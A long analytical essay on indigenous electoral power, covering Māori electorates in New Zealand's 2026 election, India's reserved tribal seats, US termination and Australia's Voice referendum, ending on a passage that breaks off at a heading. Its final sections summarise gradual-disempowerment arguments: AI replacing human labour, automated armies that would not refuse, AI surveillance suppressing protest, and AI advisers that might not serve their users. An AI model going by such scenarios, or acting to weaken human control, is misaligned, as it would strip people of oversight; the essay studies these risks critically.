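Māori took part in the November 2026 election in unusually large numbers. Hill (2026) reported in *Māori overseas enrolments almost double ahead of election* that 600,110 had enrolled by late October, about 33,000 more than in 2023, and that the number enrolled on the Māori roll from overseas had nearly doubled to 13,221. Turnout in the Māori electorates was 72.9 per cent, which Tahana notes was the highest since 1996. It was still below the final national figure of 77.2 per cent, but the gap had shrunk from about ten points to four.

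Most of these voters wanted a different government. The journalist Liam Rātana (2026) reports in *Te Pāti Māori holds five seats despite turmoil, as Greens surge* that, in preliminary results, Labour led the party vote in all seven Māori electorates and the Greens took about 36 per cent across them, up from 9 per cent in 2023. So the two parties together had more than 70 per cent.

Te Pāti Māori had encouraged this by asking supporters to give it only their electorate vote. Its party vote was worth one seat, so four of its five electorate seats were overhang seats, added to the usual 120 without taking any from Labour or the Greens. In Rātana's *‘Another long three years’* (2026), political commentator Matt McCarten describes a handshake deal between Labour's Willie Jackson and Te Pāti Māori's president, John Tamihere. Nobody on the left had planned for National's own overhang.

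The governing coalition had 65 seats, one short of a majority, with 40 for National, 13 for ACT and 12 for New Zealand First, according to MacManus. The other 65 went to Labour (36), the Greens (17), the centrist party Opportunity (seven) and Te Pāti Māori (five). Each overhang seat also changes the size of parliament, so very small shifts in single electorates would have changed who could govern. In each alternative below, Labour and the Greens keep their totals because list seats offset any electorate won or lost.

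| Outcome | Seats in parliament | Needed for a majority | Coalition | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual result | 130 | 66 | 65 | 65 |
| Greens win Te Tai Tokerau from Te Pāti Māori | 129 | 65 | 65 | 64 |
| Te Pāti Māori holds Te Tai Tonga | 131 | 66 | 65 | 66 |
| National wins Wairarapa | 131 | 66 | 66 | 65 |
| Labour wins Takanini | 129 | 65 | 64 | 65 |

Te Pāti Māori needed all five of its seats to keep the coalition from a majority. The closest was Te Tai Tokerau, where Aperahama Edwards led Hūhana Lyndon of the Greens by 497 votes on election night. Had Lyndon won, the left would have had one member fewer, and Luxon could have kept governing with the same partners. In that sense Māori electorate votes decided the election as much as any votes did, though others were also decisive. Donnell (2026) points out in *The tiny what-ifs that could have swung the election* that 41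 people in Wairarapa could have given the coalition its majority by voting for National instead of Labour.

Te Pāti Māori lost Te Tai Tonga, which covers the South Island and part of Wellington, to Labour, whose win there added nothing to the left's total. Bayden Barber, who chairs the Ngāti Kahungunu tribe, said at Rātana that keeping the seat would have been "a difference maker". On the final figures, if Te Pāti Māori had kept it, the opposition parties and Opportunity could have formed a majority of one, giving Opportunity a choice of governments. Te Pāti Māori had expelled the sitting member, Tākuta Ferris, after a bitter dispute in 2025. He stood as an independent and was fourth on election night, behind the party's new candidate.

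Some Māori votes might have counted for more on the general roll. Labour lost Takanini, in south Auckland, by 459 votes. Farrar estimates that it was one of the seats National would have lost without a separate Māori roll. Te Pāti Māori led by more than 10,400 votes in Hauraki-Waikato and 7,200 in Tāmaki Makaurau. A few hundred Labour supporters in Takanini could have moved to the general roll before the August deadline without endangering a Māori seat, although nobody could have known then that their votes there would matter.

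The coalition's earlier enrolment deadline may also have mattered. The political scientist Lara Greaves estimates that it may have affected around 84,000 votes across the whole population. If those people had voted as late enrollers did in earlier elections, Donnell writes, Labour and the Greens would probably have gained a seat or two each, enough to govern with Opportunity. The estimate is uncertain because some people who used to enrol late no doubt enrolled earlier this time.

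### Who has the bargaining power

Te Pāti Māori doesn't want to supply the coalition's missing vote, and New Zealand First has ruled out working with it. The opposition parties can't govern even with Opportunity, because together they would have exactly half of the seats. So Opportunity is the only party both able and possibly willing to complete a majority. Māori electorates turned out in 2026 in the largest numbers since 1996, when they backed a party that could choose between two governments, but most of the members they elected this time did not have that choice.

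Luxon promised during the campaign not to work with Opportunity, but dropped the promise once the final results came out on 27 November. Two days later he met its leader, Qiulae Wong, and his spokesperson called the meeting constructive (The Straits Times, *New Zealand PM Luxon holds 'constructive' coalition talks with Opportunity's Wong*, 2026). By early December there was no agreement. Oliver (2026), in *Kingmaker or spoiler?*, thinks a government is unlikely before the new year. If the talks fail, the country may have to vote again.

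ACT and New Zealand First want to abolish the Waitangi Tribunal as well as the Māori seats, and Seymour has said he may ask for his referendum on the seats as part of a deal. Opportunity insists on leaving the tribunal alone (Chapman, 2026, *Untangling the spider’s web of coalition negotiations*). It also refuses to accept Peters as foreign minister, and New Zealand First had ruled out working with Opportunity. Before the election, Wong promised to undo the changes to the marine and coastal law and repeal legislation that had removed references to the treaty.

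Opportunity's position is weaker than the word "kingmaker" implies. A November poll found that two-thirds of its voters wanted it to support the left, but the two together don't have enough seats to govern. Opportunity can support the coalition, from inside or outside the cabinet, or risk a new election in which it might lose its seats. National knows this and can press Opportunity for concessions. If Wong has to choose which promises to keep, those on the treaty will compete with everything else the party wants.

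Opportunity's bottom line could still protect the tribunal, since ACT and New Zealand First can't abolish it without votes from other parties. Opportunity's one Māori member, Eden Skipper, who is 28 and new to parliament, has said he would not support abolishing it. National could also refuse to support abolition. Before the election, Tama Potaka, one of National's senior Māori members, would not commit to keeping the tribunal and said it was a matter for the party's leaders.

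## How far representation changes policy

In the United States and New Zealand, it is hard to tell whether indigenous representatives caused a policy or owed their election to the same shift in opinion that produced it. India offers better evidence because its constitution reserves seats for tribal peoples by formula, and the number of seats has changed on a timetable that state governments do not control. Tribal legislators and councillors there have brought their people more money and work, mostly by winning them a larger share of existing government spending.

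### Reserved seats for India's tribes

India reserves seats in its national parliament and state assemblies for two groups. The Scheduled Tribes, about 8 per cent of the population, are mostly rural peoples with their own cultures, many of whom live in forests and hills. India's government does not regard them as more indigenous than other Indians, but their history of isolation, poverty and lost land resembles that of indigenous peoples elsewhere. The Scheduled Castes, about 16 per cent, are castes that others treated as untouchable. Only members of the group can stand for a reserved seat, but everyone in the constituency can vote. In New Zealand's Māori electorates, by contrast, anyone can stand but only people on the Māori roll can vote.

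States with more tribal seats also have more tribal people, so comparing states would not isolate the effect of the seats. Pande (2003), in *Can Mandated Political Representation Increase Policy Influence for Disadvantaged Minorities?*, gets round this by using differences in when states' seats change. A group's share of the seats has to match its share of the state's population at the last census, but a change takes effect only at the first state election after a commission has revised the seats, and states vote in different years. Suppose the tribal share of the population rises from 10 to 12 per cent in two states, and one votes in 1972 and the other in 1974. For two years both have the same tribal share, but only the first has the extra tribal legislators. If only that state's budget changes, the new legislators are the likely reason.

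Pande applied this idea to 16 states from 1960 to 1992. In simplified form, the equation was

*O* = *a* + *b* + *γR* + *δP* + other factors

Here *O* is a policy, such as the share of the state budget spent on tribal welfare. *R* is the group's share of seats and *P* is its share of the population. The terms *a* and *b* account for lasting differences between states and for nationwide changes from year to year. *γ* is then the effect of the seats themselves.

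One more percentage point of seats for the Scheduled Tribes raised tribal welfare's share of state spending by 0.8 points, according to the summary in Owens, Upward and Vinod (2026), *From quotas to classrooms*. This is a large effect, because the average state spent about 3 per cent of its budget on tribal welfare. An extra point of seats for the Scheduled Castes had no effect on spending on their welfare, but it raised the quota of state government jobs for the two groups by 0.6 points.

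Some of the money probably came from other programmes. In an earlier version of the study, Pande (2002) found that total spending did not rise, and that education's share of the budget fell by almost 0.4 percentage points for each extra percentage point of seats for either group. Tribal children may therefore have lost some schooling in exchange for hostels and housing.

These results count against a simple theory of elections, in which parties choose whatever policies will win a majority and make their legislators stick to them. Under that theory, it would not matter who held the seats. In Pande's model, legislators pursue their own preferences and a minority's influence grows with its number of seats. This holds only if legislators bargain and every group gets some say. If the majority of legislators imposed its wishes, it could block all spending aimed at the minority.

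Pande also checked whether the groups did better when they were pivotal, meaning that the ruling party relied on their legislators for its majority, and found no consistent gain. Tribal welfare spending was lower when Scheduled Caste legislators were pivotal and higher when one party dominated the assembly, which usually meant more tribal legislators on the winning side. Tribes seem to have gained more from having members in a strong governing party than from holding the balance of power. That fits New Zealand, where Māori made some of their largest gains under Labour governments with secure majorities.

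Welfare spending does not always reach the poor, so Chin and Prakash used the same delays to study poverty, with data up to 2000, in *The redistributive effects of political reservation for minorities* (2011). They estimate that raising the share of tribal seats by one percentage point cut the poverty rate by 1.1 percentage points overall and by 1.2 in rural areas. Seats for the Scheduled Castes had no measurable effect.

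The estimate for tribal seats looks too large to take literally. In 2004–05, poor tribal people made up about 4 per cent of India's population. If they alone had benefited, an increase of one percentage point in the share of tribal seats would have lifted more than a quarter of them out of poverty. Either other poor people gained too, as Chin and Prakash think happened in the cities, or the true effect is smaller.

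### Village councils in tribal areas

The evidence from village councils is the most convincing because it comes from comparing near neighbours. In *Does Political Affirmative Action Work, and for Whom?*, Gulzar, Haas and Pasquale (2020) studied the Scheduled Areas, parts of nine states where the constitution gives tribal peoples special protection. A 1996 law reserved every council chair and at least half of the council seats in these areas for the Scheduled Tribes. States held their first elections under the law between 2000 and 2010.

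The study compared 32,641 villages within 10 kilometres of a boundary between a Scheduled Area and the rest of the same state. Villages on the two sides were similar before the elections. The main outcome was work under a national programme that promises every rural household 100 days of work a year at the minimum wage. Local councils help choose the projects and the workers.

| Group | Difference in days worked inside Scheduled Areas, 2012–13 |
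|---|---|
| Scheduled Tribes | 24.1% more |
| Scheduled Castes | no clear difference |
| Everyone else | 12.5% fewer |
| All workers | no clear difference |

The reserved offices changed who got the work but not the total amount. Villages inside the boundary were also about 3 percentage points more likely to have gained a road under another national programme than villages outside, where the rate was 13 per cent. Nearly all of the extra work for tribal people came in villages where they were not the largest group. Where they were the largest, Gulzar and colleagues found little difference between the two sides of the boundary, probably because tribal voters there already had enough influence.

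Tribal councils also seem to have affected what outsiders could do with the land. *Representation and Forest Conservation* (Gulzar, Lal and Pasquale, 2023) found that the 1996 law increased tree cover by an average of 3 per cent a year. Councils elsewhere, which lacked the same guaranteed tribal seats, had no such effect, and a 2006 law on forest rights had no measurable further effect. Conflict over mining increased after the council elections, which suggests that the new councils helped villagers organise against mines.

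But *Can indigenous political representation improve forest conservation?*, published in May 2026, found nearly the opposite in the state of Chhattisgarh. Forest cover was lower in villages that had only the reserved councils, and higher in those that had only a reserved seat in the state assembly. Villagers may want to use a forest as well as protect it, so forest cover doesn't reliably measure whether they got what they wanted.

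### Why tribes and castes gained different things

Geography probably explains part of the difference between the two groups. Tribal people often live in the same villages, so a housing scheme there reaches mostly them. They are a majority in about half of the constituencies reserved for them. The Scheduled Castes are a minority in every constituency, so their legislators need votes from other castes. Gulzar, Haas and Pasquale cite interviews in which Scheduled Caste politicians worried that voters would think they favoured their own group too much.

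A job quota suits a scattered group better, because its members can use it wherever they live. The Scheduled Castes are also better educated on average, so more of them qualify. But government jobs rarely go to the very poor, which would explain why these seats had no effect on poverty. *Politics of Dignity* (2026) adds that low-status groups seek government posts partly to weaken the social hierarchy. If so, poverty rates don't measure much of what the Scheduled Castes were trying to achieve.

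Chin and Prakash tested two of these explanations. Tribal seats did not reduce poverty more in states where tribal people were more isolated, although the measure of isolation used whole districts and may have been too coarse. Seats for the Scheduled Castes did less to reduce poverty in states where the population was more divided by caste.

Later studies of the Scheduled Castes have had mixed results. Owens and colleagues compared constituencies on either side of the cut-off for a reserved seat and found no effect on general development. But after a 2010 law required private schools to offer free places, private enrolment was 1.6 percentage points higher in the reserved constituencies. EGAP's *Do Party Politics Undermine Ethnic Quotas?* describes a study in which village quotas did little to reduce inequality. The quotas rotated between villages, which gave leaders less reason to build support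 within their own group.

The wealth gap between the Scheduled Castes and others narrowed in the state of Bihar, where quotas for council heads stayed in place for ten years. Kumar and Sharan (2023), in *The distributional consequences of political reservations*, found that these quotas worked best where the group was neither very small nor very large and was not divided into many sub-castes. Very small groups made gains at first but often failed to win office once the quota ended.

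### How far India resembles the settler states

The direction of these effects probably carries over to rich settler states, but their size does not. An eighth Māori electorate would add about 0.8 percentage points to the Māori electorates' share of a 120-seat parliament. At Pande's rate, that would move about 0.7 per cent of government spending to Māori programmes, or more than NZ$900 million a year on a budget of around NZ$140 billion. All treaty settlements over more than three decades have cost only about three times that amount in total.

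India's Scheduled Tribes number more than 100 million and are a large part of the electorate in some states. In most settler countries, an additional indigenous legislator would join very few others. Indian states also had large unmet needs for basic services, so moving a little money could make a visible difference. In richer countries, formulas distribute much of the money for indigenous people, as they did for most of the 2021 tribal relief funds in the United States, so a single legislator has less chance to redirect it.

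The village council results are more relevant because Indigenous people also control some local governments in settler states. In San Juan County, Utah, for example, Navajo commissioners held two of the three seats for a time. Like the village councils, these governments spend money that comes from elsewhere. The Indian evidence suggests that such control can change who benefits even when the total budget stays the same.

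India's constitution reserves seats in parliament and the state assemblies, but the provision expires unless parliament renews it, so the seats still depend on the majority's support. Parliament has renewed it every ten years or so, and the current term runs until 2030.

### Termination in the United States

The U.S. Congress adopted its termination policy in August 1953, 29 years after making all Indians citizens. Supporters spoke of freeing Indians from federal control and also wanted to save money. A terminated tribe lost federal recognition and services, and its land lost the trust status that had protected it from sale and state taxes. Over the next decade or so, the government terminated more than 100 tribes and bands, most of them small. Together they had about 12,000 members and more than 1.3 million acres. A separate 1953 law gave five states authority over crimes and civil disputes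 on most reservations within their borders, without requiring tribal consent.

The Menominee of Wisconsin had a forest of more than 230,000 acres and a sawmill, and they paid for many of their own services. They had also won $8.5 million from the federal government, which had mismanaged the forest. When they asked Congress to release part of the money, Senator Arthur Watkins of Utah, the leading advocate of termination, told them they had to accept termination first. A tribal meeting agreed by 169 votes to 5, though many members thought they were voting for the payment. A later meeting unanimously rejected termination, but Congress passed the act anyway in 1954.

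Termination took effect in 1961. The reservation became the poorest county in Wisconsin, its hospital closed, and the company that now held the tribe's land began selling lakeside plots to outsiders to help pay its taxes.

The right to vote gave the Menominee almost no protection. The tribe had only around 3,000 members, and the 1950 census counted just 343,000 American Indians in all, about one American in 440. Congress did drop its plan to terminate the tribes of Montana's Flathead reservation after they and the state's senators objected. One senator, James Murray, won re-election in November 1954 by fewer than 2,000 votes, a margin that Native voters could have supplied. But he also sympathized with the tribes and kept trying to overturn the termination policy after the election. The Turtle Mountain Band of North Dakota also avoided termination, after its leaders went to Washington and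 described how poor their people already were.

Several things reversed the policy. States had to pay for services that Washington had dropped. In 1968 the U.S. Supreme Court ruled that the Menominee had kept their treaty rights to hunt and fish. In 1970 tribal members, including the social worker Ada Deer, founded a group called DRUMS to stop the land sales. They protested at sales offices, marched to the state capital and lobbied Congress. President Richard Nixon rejected termination in a message to Congress in July 1970, and in December 1973 he signed a law restoring the tribe. The House of Representatives had passed it by 404 votes to 3.

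Congress restored most of the other terminated tribes over the following decades, though many did not get their land back. The Klamath of Oregon regained federal recognition in 1986 but not their reservation, much of which had become national forest. Congress formally repudiated the 1953 resolution in 1988.

### Australia's Voice referendum

In 2017, Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander delegates meeting at Uluru, in central Australia, asked for a Voice to Parliament, an Indigenous body established in the constitution that could advise parliament and the government. It would have had no veto, and parliament would have decided its membership and powers. Changing Australia's constitution requires a majority of voters nationally and a majority in at least four of the six states.

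The Labor government of Anthony Albanese held the Voice referendum on 14 October 2023. The main opposition, the Liberal and National parties, campaigned for No. About 60 per cent of voters chose No, which also won in every state. The No side's lead of 3.2 million votes was more than three times the indigenous population, including children. If indigenous people had cast 3 per cent of the votes, all for Yes, the Voice would still have needed the support of about 48.5 per cent of other voters to win nationally.

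Many indigenous communities voted the other way.

| Place | Yes vote |
|---|---|
| Australia | 40% |
| Wadeye, Northern Territory | 92% |
| Tiwi Islands, Northern Territory | 84% |
| Mornington Island, Queensland | 78% |
| Palm Island, Queensland | 75% |

The Yes vote averaged about 63 per cent across polling areas where most residents were indigenous. These results do not show how all indigenous Australians voted, because most of them live in cities and towns where other voters greatly outnumber them. Turnout was also low in many remote communities.

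Some of the best-known opponents of the Voice were Aboriginal. Senator Jacinta Nampijinpa Price argued that it would divide Australians by race, while Senator Lidia Thorpe thought it would be powerless and wanted a treaty instead. Two polls in early 2023 put indigenous support at around 80 per cent, though it may have fallen by October, as national support did. A majority of indigenous voters probably chose Yes, but nobody can give a reliable percentage.

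Small minorities are at a disadvantage in a referendum because they have nothing to trade. In a parliament, their representatives can offer their votes on one bill in return for help with another. South Australia's parliament created a state Voice by ordinary law in March 2023. Seven months later, 64 per cent of the state's voters rejected a national Voice in a referendum.

Referendums can still go well for a minority when the majority is sympathetic. Both main parties supported the 1967 referendum on Aboriginal people, and nearly 91 per cent of voters approved it, even though Aboriginal people had less voting strength then than in 2023.

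### When votes deserve the credit

Indigenous peoples have also made large gains without first winning over voters or parties. In 1992 Australia's High Court ruled in favour of Eddie Mabo and other Torres Strait Islanders who claimed their traditional land, and held that indigenous title to land could have survived British settlement. Parliament responded the next year with a law that gave many indigenous groups a right to negotiate over mining on land they claim. This gives them some bargaining power even where they have very few votes, because a company that wants the minerals cannot simply go elsewhere.

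A policy counts as a gain from a group's votes if it passes three tests:

1. The group was pivotal, or politicians had good reason to expect that it would be.
2. The policy followed, in practice as well as in law.
3. The policy probably would not have come anyway, through a sympathetic majority, a court ruling, protest or the group's control of land.

Holding the deciding votes is not enough to change policy. Māori members could have stopped the foreshore and seabed law, but it passed. The last test is usually the hardest to apply, and the best evidence for it comes from comparison with a similar place where the group lacked the same power.

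The restoration of the Menominee fails the first test. Nixon carried Wisconsin by about 180,000 votes in 1972, and the restoration bill passed the House by 404 to 3, so neither outcome depended on a small group. The policy did follow, since the tribe regained recognition and its remaining land went back into trust, but Menominee votes contributed little to that result. DRUMS may have brought restoration sooner, but it succeeded through protest and lobbying, and by 1973 few members of Congress still wanted to defend termination.

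The extra work for tribal people in India's Scheduled Areas is much stronger evidence that representation changes policy. Council chairs had real power over the programme, and tribal workers got more days of work. Similar villages just across the boundary did not see the same gain, so it probably would not have happened anyway. But the number of tribal voters was much the same on both sides. The main difference was the rule that reserved the offices for tribal candidates, which therefore explains most of the gain. Tribal voters were too few to create the reserved offices on their own, and the 1996 law that did so passed in a national parliament where tribal members held fewer than a tenth of the seats.

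## Whether the vote keeps its force when the state no longer needs its voters

India's tribal peoples have reserved seats because a much larger population agreed to them. Some AI researchers think such majorities are also less secure than they look. They believe governments treat citizens well mainly because they need citizens' labour, taxes and military service, and that elections would lose much of their force if AI systems supplied all three. Oil-rich states offer one test of this idea, since their governments can fund themselves with oil revenue rather than their people's work. Indigenous history offers another, because settler governments gave the vote to peoples they hardly needed.

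### The dependence argument

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a future in which people lose influence over economies, cultures and states as AI takes over their roles. This could happen without any AI system rebelling or seizing power. Each could do what its owner asked, while companies and governments that still relied on people fell behind those that did not.

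Their case about states, which one can call the dependence argument, has five steps:

1. Modern states broadly serve the people they govern, but nothing guarantees this.
2. Two kinds of control keep them doing it. People exercise explicit control when they vote or take part in public consultations. Implicit control comes from the state's need for workers, taxpayers, soldiers and officials.
3. AI can increasingly fill those roles.
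4. As the state's need for people shrinks, implicit control weakens, and explicit control weakens with it.
5. Competition with other states pushes governments to accept this, even if their leaders would rather not.

People might then go on voting in states whose decisions had little to do with what they wanted.

The argument depends mostly on the claim about implicit control. David Duvenaud, a University of Toronto computer scientist who co-wrote the paper, defended that claim in an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, using a story he credits to the political scientist Allan Dafoe. In the story, Prussia began educating ordinary people in the 1700s because armies with muskets were beating knights and poorly armed peasants, and musket armies needed soldiers with some education. The elites disliked the idea but had to compete. "Life can only get so bad when you're needed,"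 Duvenaud said, and he thinks the same pressure could work in reverse if states no longer need their people.

A ballot counts the same however useful the voter is, but it has force only if someone makes the loser leave office, and so far that has always taken the cooperation of many people. A government that ignored an election result today would still need soldiers to obey it, officials to carry out its orders and taxpayers to keep paying, and any of them could refuse. The best point in Kulveit and colleagues' argument is that an automated army would not refuse, and that AI surveillance could stop protests before they began.

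Voters could also lose control in a less obvious way. Politicians might come to rely on AI systems to recommend and draft laws and to explain existing ones. Voters would still elect the politicians, but neither group would understand much of what the government did.

Taxing AI companies and paying everyone an income would address poverty but not people's loss of political power. A government depends on the people whose taxes fund it, and that dependence reverses when people live on government payments. Duvenaud expects people without jobs to spend much of their time campaigning for larger payments, which governments would find so disruptive that they would restrict protest. His interviewer, Rob Wiblin, saw a tension in this, because Duvenaud describes people as both too weak to keep their rights and too effective for governments to tolerate. Both can be true if unrest gives governments a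 motive to crack down and automation removes their reason not to. But that requires the police and army to be largely automated before the unrest becomes serious, and serious unrest could easily come first.

Drago and Laine (2025) make a similar argument in economic terms in *The Intelligence Curse*. They think powerful organisations care about ordinary people because people bring in money as workers and taxpayers, and because they affect who stays in power by voting or threatening revolt. To show how much this can change, they cite research on bronze and iron. Bronze was so scarce that only a small elite could fight with it, but iron could arm whole infantries, and wealth became more equal after it spread.

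On this account, AI would end most people's value as a source of money, but they would still have separate leverage through the vote. Drago and Laine think a country probably has to be a democracy to avoid the outcome they fear. They suggest that one warning sign would be a government drawing most of its money from AI companies, since it would start to resemble a government that depends on oil revenue. In 2022, corporate taxes supplied 11.5 per cent of the average rich country's government revenue.

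Kulveit and colleagues make their argument in a stronger and a weaker form. In their summary, they write that institutions have kept serving people's interests only because they needed people. If so, a group that the state does not need should be unable to get or keep a meaningful vote. Elsewhere they write that this need may matter more than elections do in keeping institutions on that course. In that case, a state that no longer needed people could still serve them, but it would be more likely to stop.

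### Governments that live on oil

A rentier state is one whose government relies largely on income from abroad, such as oil sales. If governments listen to citizens because they need tax revenue, rentier states should be less democratic than others.

Ross (2001), in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, tested this with data on 113 countries from 1971 to 1997. He scored each country from 0 to 10, with 10 the most democratic, and measured its reliance on oil by fuel exports as a percentage of GDP. In simplified form, his equation was

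*D* = *a* + *βO* + *γL* + other factors

Here *D* is the democracy score, *O* is reliance on oil five years earlier, and *L* is the country's own score five years earlier. The other factors include income, the Muslim share of the population and whether the country belonged to the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Because the equation includes *L*, *β* measures the effect of oil after accounting for the country's earlier score. Ross estimated *β* at about −0.035. A country with fuel exports worth 45 per cent of GDP, roughly Kuwait's level, would therefore score about 1.5 points lower than a similar country without fuel exports.

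The effect also appeared outside the Middle East. Exports of other minerals had a similar effect, but exports of food and other farm products did not. That fits the dependence argument, since farming employs many people and brings governments little money directly, while an oil field needs few workers. But oil money also pays for patronage and police, which could keep a ruler in power even if the state still needed its people.

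Ross also found that oil did much more damage to democracy in poor countries. The table gives his predictions for a country of 20 million people that discovers enough oil to export $10 billion worth a year. The predictions allow for the extra income, which on its own favours democracy.

| Income per person before the discovery | Predicted change in the democracy score |
|---|---|
| $800 | −0.93 |
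| $1,720 | −0.54 |
| $8,000 | −0.16 |

Comparing countries can mislead if oil states differ from others in lasting ways that the equation leaves out. A badly governed country may also rely on oil because few other industries can grow there. Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, therefore compared each country with its own past, using data from 1800 onward. This method, known as country fixed effects, removes the influence of anything about a country that stays the same. They found no general tendency for resource wealth to make countries less democratic. This was consistent with Ross's earlier analysis, in which the oil effect was no longer statistically significant when he used fixed effects.

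Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, then reanalysed Haber and Menaldo's data and found that the result depended on the period. No country produced $100 worth of oil per person before 1918, and only four did in 1949, so data from most of the years since 1800 could show little about oil's effects. Until the 1970s, a few foreign companies kept most of the profits. Governments across the developing world then nationalised their oil industries or renegotiated the contracts, and began to receive the money themselves.

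Between 1940 and 1980, oil producers and other countries became democratic at almost the same rate. After 1980, countries without much oil did so at more than twice the producers' rate. The difference remained when Andersen and Ross used fixed effects. Haber and Menaldo had followed 53 countries that relied on natural resources and found that most became more democratic over time, but countries without oil made much more progress.

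Andersen and Ross have the stronger argument because the timing fits their explanation. Oil could free a government from depending on taxpayers only once the government received the money. But their evidence is that oil helped dictatorships last longer. It does not show that established democracies stop obeying their voters when they become rich in oil, which is closer to what people in today's democracies would have to fear from AI. Drago and Laine cite a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti, which found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but that those with fairly strong democracies did not.

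Norway is the usual example of a democracy that has stayed in control of wealth its citizens did not have to work for. It was a stable democracy with little corruption before it found oil, and its national oil fund now holds more than $300,000 per citizen. Duvenaud contrasts it with Saudi Arabia, where members of the wider royal family get comfortable posts that they can easily lose by making trouble. But oil supplies only about 30 per cent of the Norwegian government's revenue, and Norwegians still do nearly all the country's other work, including in its army and courts. Even Saudi Arabia needs soldiers and officials. No oil state has been able to do without people altogether, so none can show what would happen if a government could.

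Oil states also show that a government may look after people without letting them decide anything. Oman and Equatorial Guinea had similar oil and gas income per person, and one autocrat ruled each country for decades. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, while in Equatorial Guinea infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, whom Drago and Laine cite, think rulers such as Oman's built welfare states because they faced credible threats of revolt. Drago and Laine doubt that such threats would work against a government with AI surveillance and armed drones.

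### Peoples the settler states hardly needed

Kulveit and colleagues compare humanity's possible future with the position of many Indigenous peoples in North America. They distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people may live well but have much less influence, from absolute disempowerment, in which people struggle to meet basic needs or keep basic freedoms. They illustrate relative disempowerment with Indigenous cultures that have new tools for making art and sharing knowledge, and are in some ways livelier than ever, but remain marginal in the countries around them. Human culture might likewise flourish alongside a much larger culture made by AI systems.

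The comparison describes the present fairly well but leaves out how these peoples became marginal, which was mostly through epidemics, war and the loss of land. It also deals only with culture, although indigenous political history is a better test of the dependence argument.

Much of that history counts against the strong version. Indigenous people got the vote in the United States, Canada and Australia, even though all three countries could have run their economies and fought their wars without them. Military service helped some of their campaigns, but it did not decide the court cases. No settler state has since taken the vote away from indigenous people as a group, though some have made it harder to use.

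Being needed did not guarantee people the vote either. Cattle stations in northern Australia relied heavily on Aboriginal workers, yet Aboriginal people there were among the last in the country to get the vote. Plantations in the American South depended on enslaved people, who had no political rights. An employer who depends on cheap labour may have good reason to keep the workers from voting. Being needed probably protects people from being abandoned or killed much better than it protects their political rights. Duvenaud's own example of North Korea, which has to feed its farmers and soldiers, is consistent with this.

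Other episodes support the dependence argument. Māori chiefs, for example, lost much of their bargaining power once there were enough settlers to manage without them.

Hawaii resembles the AI case more closely. Sugar planters had brought in workers from abroad, so the white residents who imposed the 1887 constitution could exclude most native voters from upper-house elections without losing the plantations' labour. The new workforce does not explain the exclusion by itself, but it meant those residents had less to lose.

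A defender of the dependence argument can also explain why small peoples kept the vote without being needed. When Frank Harrison sued in Arizona in 1948, he relied on existing courts and an existing constitution, as did the state's other residents, including the workers, taxpayers and soldiers it could not do without. Those residents lost little by sharing their rights with a small minority, and openly denying the minority those rights might have weakened rules that protected everyone. If AI made all people dispensable, no larger group that the state needed would remain to keep such rules going.

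Retired people are in a similar position to those small minorities. They do little paid work and no military service, yet they vote and draw pensions. Younger workers put up with the cost of pensions partly because they have parents and expect to grow old themselves. An AI workforce would have no such reason to look after people, unless someone gave it one.

Acemoglu and Robinson's theory that elites extend the vote to prevent revolt raises the same difficulty. Indigenous minorities could not threaten a revolt, but they could join institutions in which the majorities around them had won rights long before. An automated army could leave all humans unable to credibly threaten a revolt, with no other group's institutions to join.

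This reply shows that indigenous history cannot settle what would happen to humanity as a whole. But a defender who makes it has to give up the strong version of the argument and accept that people can keep the vote without being useful if something else keeps the rules in place. In the indigenous cases, people kept the rules in place partly out of self-interest, but some judges and legislators also acted on principle. If AI systems did most of the work of courts and governments, the question would be whether they, or the people who controlled them, had similar motives.

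Indigenous peoples' small numbers also make the comparison less reassuring. National politicians could be generous because the new voters threatened almost nobody. Human voters would be a much greater threat if they still decided who controlled an economy that, according to Duvenaud, might be hundreds or thousands of times the size of today's. He expects the pressure to take power from people to be greatest while their votes still matter, and to ease once they have only a small, protected share. On that view, human votes would have to stop deciding anything important before humans had the security that small minorities have had.

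### Would people let it happen?

In *Why do we need social singularity?* (August 2026), Petr Jedlička of the Czech Academy of Sciences argues that gradual scenarios assume technology will push society in one direction while people mostly look on. His main objection is that people respond to what they expect as well as to what has already happened. If depositors believe that a bank will fail, they withdraw their money and it does fail, even if it was sound. Fear of AI could likewise start a political upheaval before AI can do what people fear, and the upheaval could then redirect or stop AI's development. Jedlička calls this a "social singularity".

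Jedlička thinks a single worldwide slide into powerlessness is unlikely, partly because he expects people to organise both for and against AI. Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023 partly over AI, while people whose jobs depended on AI companies might form a bloc to defend them. Some people would grow attached to AI companions, and others would resent being steered by machines. Countries would also differ, since the European Union regulates AI much more strictly than the United States, and China's ruling party controls both the technology and public debate about it. Early decisions could be hard to undo, as with the British law of 1846 that set the width of the country's railway track.

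He is right that Kulveit and colleagues say little about conflict. They do discuss attempts to resist, such as taxing AI revenue and requiring that humans make important decisions. But they regard limits on AI as stopgaps, because companies would try to evade them and countries that dropped them would gain an advantage. Duvenaud also expects an uneven decline, most likely a slow loss of influence followed by something faster, such as a coup.

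Jedlička's case is stronger about the route than about the outcome, and he accepts that some routes could lead to the outcome Kulveit and colleagues describe. His historical examples are mixed. The Luddites, who broke textile machines in 1811 and 1812, did not keep the machines out. The farm workers who smashed threshing machines in the Swing riots may have achieved more by helping the cause of electoral reform, since even a failed revolt can frighten the people in charge into sharing power.

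However, this kind of resistance is effective only for a limited time. A strike works only while someone needs the strikers, and a riot is frightening only while the police might lose control. The Menominee, who had little labour to withhold and very few votes, regained federal recognition by persuading a Congress that was already mostly sympathetic. People who had already lost their economic value would have to rely on the same kind of persuasion.

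Another objection is that humans would own the AI systems and so receive the profits. Duvenaud replies that the English aristocracy owned the land and had the political connections before the Industrial Revolution, but missed most of the new wealth. The example shows that owners can lose their position, but not that they usually do. The aristocrats also lost theirs to other people rather than to AI systems.

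AI advisers might also warn people in time. Duvenaud told 80,000 Hours that this was the biggest reason for hope, provided the advisers really served their users. But he worries that people may all see a disaster coming and still fail to coordinate, as they did before the First World War. He also worries that a government might not let the public have AI systems that were good at organising protests against it. Such a restriction seems the more serious problem, because it would remove the advice when people needed it most.

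### Would a peaceful loss of power be bad?

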